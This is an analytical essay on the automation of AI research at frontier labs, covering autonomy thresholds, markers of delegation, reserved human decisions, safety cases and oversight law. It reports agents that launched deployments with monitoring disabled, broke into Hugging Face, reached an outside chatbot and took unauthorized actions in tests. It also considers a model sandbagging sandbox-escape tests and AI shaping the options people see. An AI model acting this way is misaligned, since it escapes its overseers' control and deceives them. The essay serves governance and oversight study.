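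Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were split on whether regulatory red lines were a good idea. Field and colleagues defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if crossed. Participants gave reasons why some remedies might be worse than the problem, and they disagreed about timelines and suitable kinds of governance. Almost all favoured measures to make companies more transparent.

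Their predictions help explain why a line is hard to draw. Seventeen described a gradual path in which AI first speeds up people's work, then handles parts of the research under human direction, and finally runs whole research cycles by itself, with no obvious break between these stages. One professor thought that in the last stage people would become the bottleneck and companies would "try to remove the humans, by all means". A regulator who drew the line early on this path would catch ordinary coding assistants, but drawing it late might mean that few people at the company still understood the research.

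Outsiders might also not know when a company crosses a threshold. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release. The most common reasons given for internal use were that releasing such a model would help competitors and that serving customers would use scarce computing power. Those who expected public release mostly thought companies would need the revenue. If the larger group is right, a rule that applies when a company releases a model would miss the models that matter most.

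The study can't show how common these opinions are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who agreed to talk were probably more interested in the subject than those who didn't. Ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts and recommendations. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers from frontier companies, so a different mix would have given different totals. The interviews took place about a year before Anthropic's index reached 26%, so some participants may have changed their minds.

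Companies could easily satisfy some existing red lines on paper. Field and colleagues quote one from an international statement issued in Beijing: "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". A company would comply if agents designed the next model and a manager approved a one-page summary. The manager would then have only formal authority, because whoever wrote the summary would hold the real authority.

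### The case for keeping thresholds

Companies without a threshold would still face all these problems, but nobody would have a set occasion to raise them. Anthropic's policy requires it to state in each risk report whether it believes it has crossed the threshold and why, and to share the full report with at least 200 employees. METR could find a miscounted survey answer and an incomplete argument because Anthropic had to write its argument out, whereas most decisions to delegate leave no such record.

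Thresholds can also make a company act, even when acting costs time and money. When OpenAI found in August 2026 that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for hacking, it paused some of the work on Astra. A test can show fairly directly that a model broke into a system, but there is no equally clear test for AI research.

Anthropic's November announcement is weaker evidence, because a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to mention serious risks, whatever its safety policy says. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports that trading was due to start nine days after the announcement. Without the threshold, though, Anthropic could have met that legal duty with a general warning about fast progress, instead of having to say that it had crossed a specific line it had set in advance.

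Anthropic has also delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that chief executive Dario Amodei attributed the delay to a higher standard of safety and security and said no incident had prompted it. The policy allowed the delay but did not clearly require it, so a sceptic could say that the leaders' judgement caused the delay, not the threshold.

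Another defence is that companies can revise a threshold that turns out to measure the wrong thing. Anthropic has revised its policy repeatedly in 2026 and published its reasons for changing the AI R&D threshold. But a company tends to discover faults in a threshold when its models get close to it, which is also when the company gains most from moving it. Outsiders can judge a revision by checking whether models that would have crossed the old threshold would also cross the new one. In version 3.4, Anthropic made the threshold harder to cross in one respect, for a reason that fits the threshold's purpose. Four months later it still announced that it had crossed the threshold, which counts against the suspicion that it was trying to avoid doing so.

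*OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (Anews, 2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI's leaders called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people. The first threshold would be tied to whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. A shared threshold would reduce the pressure from competitors, and monitoring is more closely related to human control than research skill is. To set common benchmarks, OpenAI suggests combining other evaluations with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity is easy to compare across companies, but it is a property of the model, so it would not change if a company let that model direct more of its research.

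Anthropic's policy says it may be sensible to supplement the current threshold with earlier or easier-to-measure ones that have less demanding requirements. One candidate that would respond to task-by-task delegation is the share of research decisions that a person last changed or rejected, which a company with a good inventory could already measure. As of version 3.4, Anthropic had not added such a threshold.

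## Judging whether the transition has happened

A company that has crossed its AI R&D threshold knows something about how capable its AI is or how fast its models improve, but it still has to judge whether its research now runs without people. Several markers can help it decide, but they can conflict, partly because the line between human and autonomous research is vague.

### Why the line is vague

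If people do all forty of a company's research tasks, its research isn't autonomous. Letting agents format the charts doesn't change that, and the same seems true of each further task handed over. Yet after forty such steps, agents do everything. Philosophers call this the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, but removing every grain leaves nothing.

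Handing over the decision to adopt a result matters far more than a harmless step like handing over the charts, but it doesn't mark a clear transition either, because people can give up that decision gradually too. A reviewer might read every proposal this month, nine in ten next month and eight in ten the month after, and no single unread proposal marks the point at which her review stopped affecting the outcome.

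Philosophers disagree about whether vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can find, or no exact boundaries at all. One common approach counts a statement as true if it holds on every reasonable way of drawing the line. This gives clear answers in extreme cases. If people choose every question and reject a third of the results, the research is in human hands on any reasonable line. If agents choose the questions, do the work and put the results into the next model while managers sign summaries they haven't read, the research is no longer in human hands. Between these cases, the answer depends on where one draws the line. A working line is partly a convention, but some lines are much better than others. The law similarly treats people as adults at 18 even though they mature gradually, and 18 is a much better choice than 5.

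A company should therefore choose its line according to what will happen when it crosses it. Let p be the probability that a line of research has become autonomous, F the cost of acting if it hasn't, and M the cost of failing to act if it has. Acting is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose missing the change would lead to 50 weeks of rework. A special review that takes one week is worthwhile if p is above 1/51, or about 2%. Halting the line of research for ten weeks is worthwhile only if p is above 10/60, or about 17%. The same company can therefore sensibly set a lower threshold for the review than for the halt. If the damage could be much worse than lost time, both thresholds should be lower.

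### Markers of who controls the research

The most direct sign of the transition is a closed line of research, one in which AI leads every task. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to flag such lines when they report automation levels. Anthropic's index is the closest public measure, but a small closed line could exist even though the index averaged 26% for August.

Managers can keep a line nominally open by reserving a trivial task for a person, such as choosing the titles of papers. They can also define the line broadly. If a company treats data filtering and model architecture as one line, a single human task in architecture keeps both open. The opposite mistake is to assume that people have no influence over a closed line, since the person supervising it may reject much of what the agents produce.

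Agents also need computing power to pursue their own questions. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring how much computing power agents may allocate to experiments without human authorization, and what access they have to training runs and evaluation suites. The public figures don't measure either of these. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used agent work valued at $2,400 a day, but that figure doesn't show who chose the experiments.

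This marker can look reassuringly low when the limit is set per agent. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work in August. If each could spend $20 a day without asking, together they could spend $600,000 a day. Pistillo and colleagues would therefore count the total available to a group of agents that can coordinate. A large allowance doesn't prove autonomy, since agents might spend all of it on repeated tests of an idea that a person chose.

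Pistillo and colleagues find that people still authorize the largest steps, usually chief executives, chief scientists, responsible scaling officers or safety committees. This is the strongest public evidence against a complete handover, but it covers only the decisions that reach these people for approval. If a company requires approval for any run costing over $1 million, agents could launch twenty runs at $500,000 each without it.

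Agents can also take consequential steps that nobody authorized. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled. They recommend that companies describe every case in which an agent made a decision reserved for people.

The time people need to stop an agent matters for the same reason. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run went on for another two and a half hours. Pistillo and colleagues describe such a delay as a temporary, unintentional handover. A large incident could make it much longer. If monitors raised 5,000 flags at a company whose reviewers handle 50 transcripts a week, clearing the backlog would take

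5,000 / 50 = 100 weeks

Reviewers would presumably work faster in an emergency, though nobody knows by how much.

### METR's measurement of the pace at Anthropic

Faster progress is easier to detect than a change in who makes the decisions. Pistillo and colleagues call METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic the most extensive independent assessment to date. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to Anthropic's models.

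According to METR's summary, quoted by Mowshowitz, METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, staff surveys, data on agent spending, and internal documents about autonomous research contributions. METR also held about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic judged information too sensitive to share.

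The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This fits METR's overall estimate of about twice the historical pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the staff on the project accepted that estimate, which covers only well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline.

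The estimate is more credible because it went against METR's expectations. METR had thought a marked acceleration unlikely, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing computing power. METR is also confident that training compute did not start growing faster, which rules out one alternative explanation.

Still, the figure depends on how it is calculated. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. METR says it may be overestimating the acceleration because Anthropic's growth was unusually slow between 2023 and 2025 and because AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers. METR could also be underestimating the acceleration, as it may have given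 too little weight to signs that some growth rates have risen again recently.

It is harder to say how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR's guess of perhaps 80% applies only to the present, and METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. One possible cause is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capabilities, and the best explanation was a separate, steeper trend for reasoning models. Their scores rose roughly two to three times as fast as those of other models. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, before reasoning models were common, so part of the doubling could come from this new kind of model, which people developed.

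Staff estimates do little to show whether the transition has happened. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier. These estimates came from interviews and informal Slack polls, and METR found them hard to interpret. Like Kwa's estimate, which is based on the amount of code, they are about researchers' output, not the pace of progress.

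The most important finding for judging autonomy is that AI speeds up Anthropic's work mainly by assisting people, with fully autonomous contributions playing a smaller part. Anthropic reported this to METR, which saw some signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarises METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. A company can thus double its pace and still need its people. But "assistance" could describe a researcher who designs an experiment with an agent's help, or one who types a single sentence and accepts what comes back.

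Outsiders can't check which is more common because of Anthropic's redactions. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could show others how to go faster. That concern is reasonable for details of training methods, but it is less obviously a reason to withhold a description of who chooses the experiments, if the redacted material contains one.

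The assessment also shows why an exact threshold is hard to apply. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's uncertainty is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, even if a company's obligations depend on the difference.

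### Taking away the AI or the people

If removing AI would barely slow a company's research, AI isn't doing much of it, and the same is true of people. The two losses can add up to more than 100%, because a project that needs both people and AI is lost if either is removed. Suppose a team completes ten projects a month, but would complete only four without AI and one without people. Removing AI would reduce output by 60%, and removing people would reduce it by 90%. So even if AI is responsible for 60% of a company's research by this measure, people can be responsible for more than 40%.

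METR's figures give a rough reading for the removal of AI. If the pace is twice the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be

1 + 0.2 × (2 − 1) = 1.2

Removing AI would then cut the pace by 40%, from 2 to 1.2. With the same 80% share, the loss would be 18% if the true pace were 1.3 and 53% if it were 3. The immediate loss could be larger, because people who have worked with agents for a year would have to take over code they never read.

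Experiments that measure how much AI speeds up developers are becoming difficult to run. In February 2026, METR reported that more developers were declining to join its trials because they didn't want to work without AI. If those who benefit most stay away, the trial underestimates the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. It thinks AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but considers its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

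Removing people is easier to test, since agents don't refuse to take part. The Princeton-led shadow evaluations tested this on two projects, and the agents failed at both. A company that runs the same test on ongoing research has to continue it past the point when the agents run out of questions that people had already chosen. That could take a month, and output would look undiminished until then.

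### Whether the feedback sustains itself

The last marker is a self-sustaining loop between better AI and faster research, in which each improvement arrives sooner than the last. Doubling the pace of research isn't enough to show this, because the pace could double once and stay there.

Suppose each generation of models is twice as fast at research tasks as the one before, but 1.5 times as much work to develop. If agents' tasks take up half of a project's time, making the agents twice as fast shortens the project by a quarter. The next generation then takes

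1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125

times as long as the last, so progress slows down. If agents do everything, doubling their speed halves the time, and the next generation takes

1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

times as long, so progress speeds up. The two effects balance when agents' tasks take up two-thirds of the time. Faster agents also reduce the share of the time that their own tasks take, so the loop weakens unless the company keeps handing over more tasks. Task-by-task delegation can therefore turn a loop that would have died out into one that sustains itself.

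Claude spends about 80% of its interactive sessions at Anthropic waiting for a person, so doubling its speed would shorten them by only about 10%. A better model would also need less help, but people can still slow down AI research when AI already writes nearly all the code.

The loop's current strength is uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 note by Whitfill and Cunningham on METR's website, introduces a paper that models whether the feedback could be strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. In September, Chan, Winter and colleagues judged that the feedback was close to that strength but had not reached it. METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic, but that finding covers only the next 12 months, and METR isn't confident in it because its picture of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information.

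A company could look for a self-sustaining loop by comparing how long successive improvements of the same size take, after allowing for growth in its staff and computing power. Even a clear result would not show who was in control.

### What outsiders can check

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 metrics for AI R&D automation, and Pistillo and colleagues propose seven measures of how far a company has handed over review and decision-making. The two sets overlap a good deal.

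| What they measure | Chan, Padarath and colleagues | Pistillo and colleagues | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI can do | Scores on research tests; comparisons of AI, people and mixed teams; savings in compute for the same performance | – | Outsiders, for released models |
| Who does the work | Staff surveys; researchers' use of time; headcount; uses of compute; compute as a share of spending | Automation levels by task, with closed lines flagged | Outsiders can estimate headcount and uses of compute; the rest needs company data |
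| Whether oversight works | Tests of whether oversight catches sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; defects in AI's work; subversion incidents | Planted flaws that everyone misses; time from an agent's action to a fix | Mostly people with access to the company's systems |
| Who decides | AI's part in high-stakes decisions; lists of what AI may do | Compute that agents control; decisions reserved for people; bad proposals that people override; breaches of the limits | Outsiders can read a published list but can't see whether the company follows it |

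The measures that outsiders can check most easily are the least informative about who controls the research. Falling headcount may be a sign of automation, but a growing company could close a line of research without laying anyone off. A shift of computing power from training to running agents inside the company would suggest that agents do more of the work, but it wouldn't show who assigns it. Scores for released models can lag behind those of the models the company uses internally. Mowshowitz notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

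Some of the missing evidence would be fairly easy to collect. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend that companies start with permission lists, records of researchers' time, and surveys about AI's part in high-stakes decisions. They suggest that governments collect some of the more sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Industry totals would protect each company's secrets, but they would also hide a fully autonomous line of research at any one company.

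Pistillo and colleagues want independent assessors to examine what companies report, and doubt that voluntary access will be enough in the long run. They cite METR's assessment, in which some material was redacted and a planned check of how much compute went to safety was dropped partway through.

### Forty tasks in four lines

A fictional company has four lines of research: data filtering, training methods, model architecture and safety testing. Each has ten tasks of equal length, and the lines contribute equally to progress. AI leads ten of the forty tasks, so its average share across the lines is 25%.

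In one version of the company, AI leads three tasks each in data filtering and training methods and two in each of the other two lines. In the other version, it leads all ten tasks in data filtering and none elsewhere. Delegations tend to cluster like this because once agents do nine tasks in a line, the tenth offers the largest gain in speed. If the company instead picked ten of the forty tasks at random, the chance of picking all ten from one line would be about one in 212 million.

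Suppose that agents do their tasks ten times as fast as people. In the spread version, a line with three delegated tasks runs 1.37 times as fast as before and a line with two runs 1.22 times as fast. The company's overall pace is

(1.37 + 1.37 + 1.22 + 1.22) / 4 ≈ 1.3

In the concentrated version, data filtering could in principle run ten times as fast, but a shortage of computing power for test runs holds it to 2.2 times. The overall pace is

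(2.2 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1.3

The company has also planted ten bad proposals among those sent to the manager of data filtering. It has tried running the line for three months without AI and three months without people.

| Marker | AI's tasks spread out | AI's tasks concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks led by AI | 25% | 25% |
| Closed lines | None | Data filtering |
| Compute that data-filtering agents may use unasked | $2,000 a month | $300,000 a month, more than the line needs |
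| Bad proposals the manager stops | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Data filtering without AI | Output falls 27% | Output falls 55% |
| Data filtering without people | Work stops | Output falls 5% |
| Overall pace | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Self-sustaining loop | No | No |

The average, the pace and the feedback loop look the same in both versions, but the other five markers differ. In the concentrated version, data filtering has very probably become de facto autonomous. The manager still signs every proposal, but she stopped no more than one of ten bad ones. If she were able to stop even half of the bad proposals, a result that low would occur only about 1% of the time. The company as a whole has not made the transition, since people lead every task in the other three lines. This is only limited reassurance, because every model the company trains will learn from data that the agents selected.

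The planted proposals matter most to this verdict. If the manager had stopped nine of the ten, data filtering would still be a closed line with a large budget, but its results would depend on her. The company would then have no good reason to call it autonomous.

The spread version passes partly because of an assumption about which tasks AI leads. Suppose the ten tasks AI leads included choosing the question and judging the results in all four lines. People would still write the code and run the experiments, so no line would be closed, and work would stop if people left. But agents would decide which questions people worked on and what the answers were worth.

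## Keeping a deliberate decision in the process

A company can use planted flaws and trials without people to find out that agents now run a line of research, but only after the change has happened. *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants the industry to make a conscious decision about how to manage the move to AI that improves itself. A company that wants to make such a decision has to create occasions for it, because delegating research task by task doesn't provide any.

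### Decisions reserved for people

A non-delegable decision is one that a company commits to leave to people no matter how capable its AI becomes. Pistillo and colleagues suggest several candidates besides large training runs and deployments, including choosing which saved version of a model to develop further, delaying work because of a risk assessment, and retiring a model. Companies can't just copy such a list from an inventory of research tasks. Epoch AI's inventory, for example, covers which experiment to run next and what goes into the main model, but not whether to relax the monitoring of agents.

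Each entry should name the person who decides. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* points to a precedent in finance, where regulators make each firm name a person who supervises its automated systems. Related runs should also count as one run in the entry, so nobody can avoid approval by splitting a large run into small ones.

A person's decision also depends on which options they see. In an interview in Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, describes "agenda control", in which an AI system casts no vote but shapes the options people see. A manager could reject half of an agent's proposals and still never consider anything the agent left out. To prevent this, the company could require at least one alternative that a person wrote before reading the agent's proposal.

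Pistillo and colleagues list shutdowns of agents and training runs among the decisions a company might reserve for people. Shutdowns are a harder case because a run can do harm before anyone acts. Under guidelines that OpenAI published in September 2026, training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. People still make this decision, because they set the rule in advance. If an agent judged for itself when to stop a job, the company would have delegated a new power. It seems best to let fixed rules stop work and to require a person to restart it.

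People still make most of these decisions today, but companies have promised much less about the future. Anthropic is considering whether to require "human review and approval of certain decisions" but has not said which ones. OpenAI's September guidelines give named senior staff a veto over frontier training runs that use reinforcement learning, but OpenAI says only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" take part in the safety reviews before each new stage of a model's use. None of this settles whether people would keep their vetoes once agents seemed to be better judges.

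### How much oversight an agent needs

In October 2026 RAND published *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a perspective by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026). According to Pistillo and colleagues, it identifies an agent's level of autonomy as one factor in how much oversight the agent needs. Sarma and colleagues also warn that research agents have insider-level access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models. Anyone who compromised such an agent could subtly influence the development of future systems.

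Two agents with the same autonomy can have very different access. Suppose one agent makes code run faster on AI chips, while another designs the next model's architecture and works on its alignment. Both might work at AL4, where AI leads and people supervise. But the first mainly affects how efficiently models run, while the second could affect how the next model is trained and how people test it. A company that set oversight by automation level alone would watch both equally closely.

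Even an agent with little autonomy may need close oversight if it can edit the tests that decide whether a model is safe. A company should consider both how autonomous an agent is and what it can edit before deciding which of its actions need a person's approval. The company may still have time to do this before agents take over the largest decisions, since Sarma and colleagues find that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

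### Reviewing all the delegations together

A list of reserved decisions does little to control the many small delegations that fall outside it. The company can cover these in a periodic review by asking whether it would approve the whole arrangement if someone proposed it today.

The review's main document is the inventory, alongside a list of the human steps that make each delegation safe. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system's authority covers. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, also recommend tracking how many of those effectively making the decisions are still human.

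Because one delegation can undercut the safety argument for another, the review has to look for conflicts. A company with 40 delegated tasks has

40 × 39 / 2 = 780

pairs of tasks, which is too many to discuss. The inventory makes the job manageable. Suppose each of the 40 safety arguments relies on three human steps, and the company has 30 such steps in all. Each step then supports, on average,

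40 × 3 / 30 = 4

arguments. When a team proposes to remove a human step, the company can look up those four and re-examine them before it agrees. Some steps will support far more. If twenty arguments assume that a senior engineer reads every change to the training code, a proposal to drop that reading should go to the people who hold the reserved decisions, however minor it looks to the team.

A yearly review would be too slow, given how sharply Anthropic's index rose within six months. A quarterly review would be more suitable, with an extra one whenever a much more capable model takes over existing tasks. Reviewers should be able to hold a delegation or take it back, and should record what evidence would change their minds. People should take the main facts directly from permission records and logs, because agents writing the briefing would be choosing what reviewers could notice about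 agents.

### A safety case before a large training run

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), written mainly with internal deployment in mind, argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

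In its 28 September 2026 proposal on documenting frontier training runs, OpenAI treats full safety cases as something to work towards, because each new level of AI capability adds complexity that makes aviation's rigour hard to match.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article in Chinese by 卜, describes the procedure. The training team argues that its alignment training, sandboxes (closed environments that restrict what a model can reach) and monitoring are adequate. Another team member then writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the argument and independently estimating the risk, and the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security vulnerability, the company must immediately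 activate a plan to pause all affected runs.

The vetoes are worth most if the reviewers think independently. If three of them each had a 50% chance of noticing a fatal weakness, the chance that at least one would notice it is

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

If all three relied on the same agent-written summary, the chance might stay close to 50%. Whoever writes the dissent report should therefore work from the original records, which OpenAI's guidelines require the company to store in a form that nobody can alter.

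Some of the evidence also comes from AI. OpenAI tests its sandboxes by having teams of its strongest models try to escape from them. People would struggle to test the sandboxes as thoroughly, but a model with hidden goals might not try its hardest to escape.

These guidelines mainly concern the model in training. A safety case for the whole research process would also have to show which agents filtered the run's data, supplied its reward signal and built its tests, and which of their choices a person changed. It might include the claim that no agent could shape both the next model and the tests of that model without a person being able to notice and stop it. Catch rates for planted flaws would be evidence for this claim. If the company later removed a human step that the claim relied on, it should pause the run just as it would for a security hole.

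### Reporting to people outside the company

Outsiders can't tell from current disclosures whether any of these procedures work. Sarma and colleagues find no systematic reporting on how much of their research companies have automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's ideas.

Pistillo and colleagues want a US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to set up a task force that would quickly write a reporting standard. Companies could report confidentially to the government, publish the information, or do both. The standard would build on Pistillo and colleagues' seven measures of how far a company has handed over review and decision-making.

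There is now a common vocabulary for incidents. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, the NSA and CISA) published voluntary practices that define a "control incident". Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes this as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight, without direction from an operator or adversary. The article argues that reports should state the agent's task, the boundary it crossed, how people contained it and the effects, and should also cover near misses. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in July, agents took unauthorized real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs, and investigators found no resulting harm.

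Incident reports can't detect gradual delegation, though, because an agent that chooses a team's research questions with the team's permission hasn't crossed any boundary. The reports would need to come with regular figures on who makes which decisions.

### Whether a company can take tasks back

A company can withdraw permissions from its agents, as OpenAI did in 2026. After agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company later restored code execution in a more limited and secure form, and assessed each workload before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest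 planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

A second pause followed in September, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra but released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so at least some of this work had resumed within about two months.

Incidents prompted both pauses. Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run until January is a partial exception, since Dario Amodei said no incident had led to it. A company that reconsiders a delegation only after an incident may never reconsider one that goes smoothly, even if its people have stopped making the decisions.

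Pausing agents is also easier than replacing them with people. OpenAI could stop the work or move it to a safer environment without showing that its staff could do the work themselves. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge.

A company could check this with drills in which people take over a delegated task for a week. Suppose that reviewing the most important code changes takes 300 hours a week, and the staff who can still do it have 120 hours to spare. The company could immediately return 40% of the review to people. If those staff had only 90 hours to spare at the next drill, the share would fall to 30%, and the delegation would have become harder to reverse without anyone deciding to make it so.

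### What the law requires

Laws on frontier AI increasingly cover models that companies use internally, but they rarely ask who makes the research decisions.

| Law or proposal | Status in late November 2026 | What it means for AI research inside companies |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law since September 2025 | Large frontier developers must assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models |
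| New York's RAISE Act | Law since December 2025, with effect from 1 January 2027 | Developers must have safety and security protocols |
| EU AI Act | Law, but its application to internal use is an open question | The accompanying code of practice lists the ability to automate AI R&D as a source of systemic risk |
| FRONTIER Act | A bill in the US House of Representatives since July 2026 | Would require safety frameworks nationally and give the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers |
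| California Government Operations Agency report | Recommendations to the governor, dated 16 November 2026 | Would make companies report automation levels, as Anthropic has done voluntarily |

SB 53 is the clearest of the laws in force. It requires large developers to manage the risk and to send summaries of their assessments of internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. But a company could carefully assess a model's potential for catastrophe without stating which decisions its agents make. Pistillo and colleagues find that existing and proposed laws mostly don't require specific information about delegation. The Government Operations Agency's recommendation would begin to fill that gap if the legislature acted on it. The reports would need to break the information down by task and line of research, because averages can hide a closed line.

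People disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers AI that a company uses only internally. Pistillo sets out arguments that a company puts a system "into service" when its own staff use it, and that the Act can also apply when people in the EU use the system's output. But the Act exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, as well as research and testing before a system reaches the market. There would be a relatively strong case for applying these exemptions to an agent used only to help build the next model. The use of AI most likely to lead to autonomous research could therefore be among the hardest to regulate under the Act.

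Companies have some room to interpret these duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its obligations under the California and EU rules. It applies to released models and, "in some cases", to internal ones, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. An agent that openly chose research questions because its users had asked it to would not be circumventing oversight.

The FRONTIER Act would add outside checks by independent verification organisations. California passed its own law on such organisations in September 2026. Neither measure would by itself require a company to reserve a decision for people.

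### Cost, competition and paper compliance

Deliberation costs far less than rebuilding and monitoring systems, though companies can object to the expense of both. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's stricter security after the Hugging Face attack caused significant costs and delays to its frontier research, but most of that expense came from rebuilding and monitoring its systems. If ten senior people spent two days each quarter on a review, they would use 80 working days a year, or about 0.02% of the roughly 440,000 available to a research organisation of 2,000 people. A safety case that held up a large run for a week would cost much more, which is a reason to write it while the team is still preparing the run.

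Competition is a stronger objection. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises OpenAI's argument that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals. OpenAI proposes shared thresholds in response, but has not specified where the first should lie or how a developer would pass it. Sharing thresholds across borders would be even harder. IFP, a US think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify that both countries follow them.

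Reserving decisions for people also has smaller downsides than restricting how much research AI does. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI but gives his own views, warns that fear of self-improving AI could lead to policies that ignore economic growth, national security and competition between countries. Yet he wants people to keep control of AI development "not just in name but in actual fact", and supports laws to ensure it. A list of decisions reserved for people is compatible with both positions, because agents can still do as much of the other work as the company likes. It still slows research, since the last tasks left to people are the ones that hold it up most.

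People may still follow the procedures only as a formality. A colleague could write a polite dissent report, and three busy executives could decline to use their vetoes. OpenAI's guidelines are meant to prevent this by making the senior leaders in charge of a run answerable for its safety case in their performance reviews. That gives the leaders a reason to take the case seriously, but also a reason to insist afterwards that it was sound, even if it wasn't.

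Records of approval can't settle whether reviewers are doing their job. Suppose careful reviewers would reject 5% of the safety cases they receive. The chance that they would approve twenty in a row is

0.95^20 = 36%

so twenty approvals without a veto would be unremarkable even if everyone had read every page. An auditor would learn more by submitting one case with a serious flaw in it and seeing whether anyone stopped the run.
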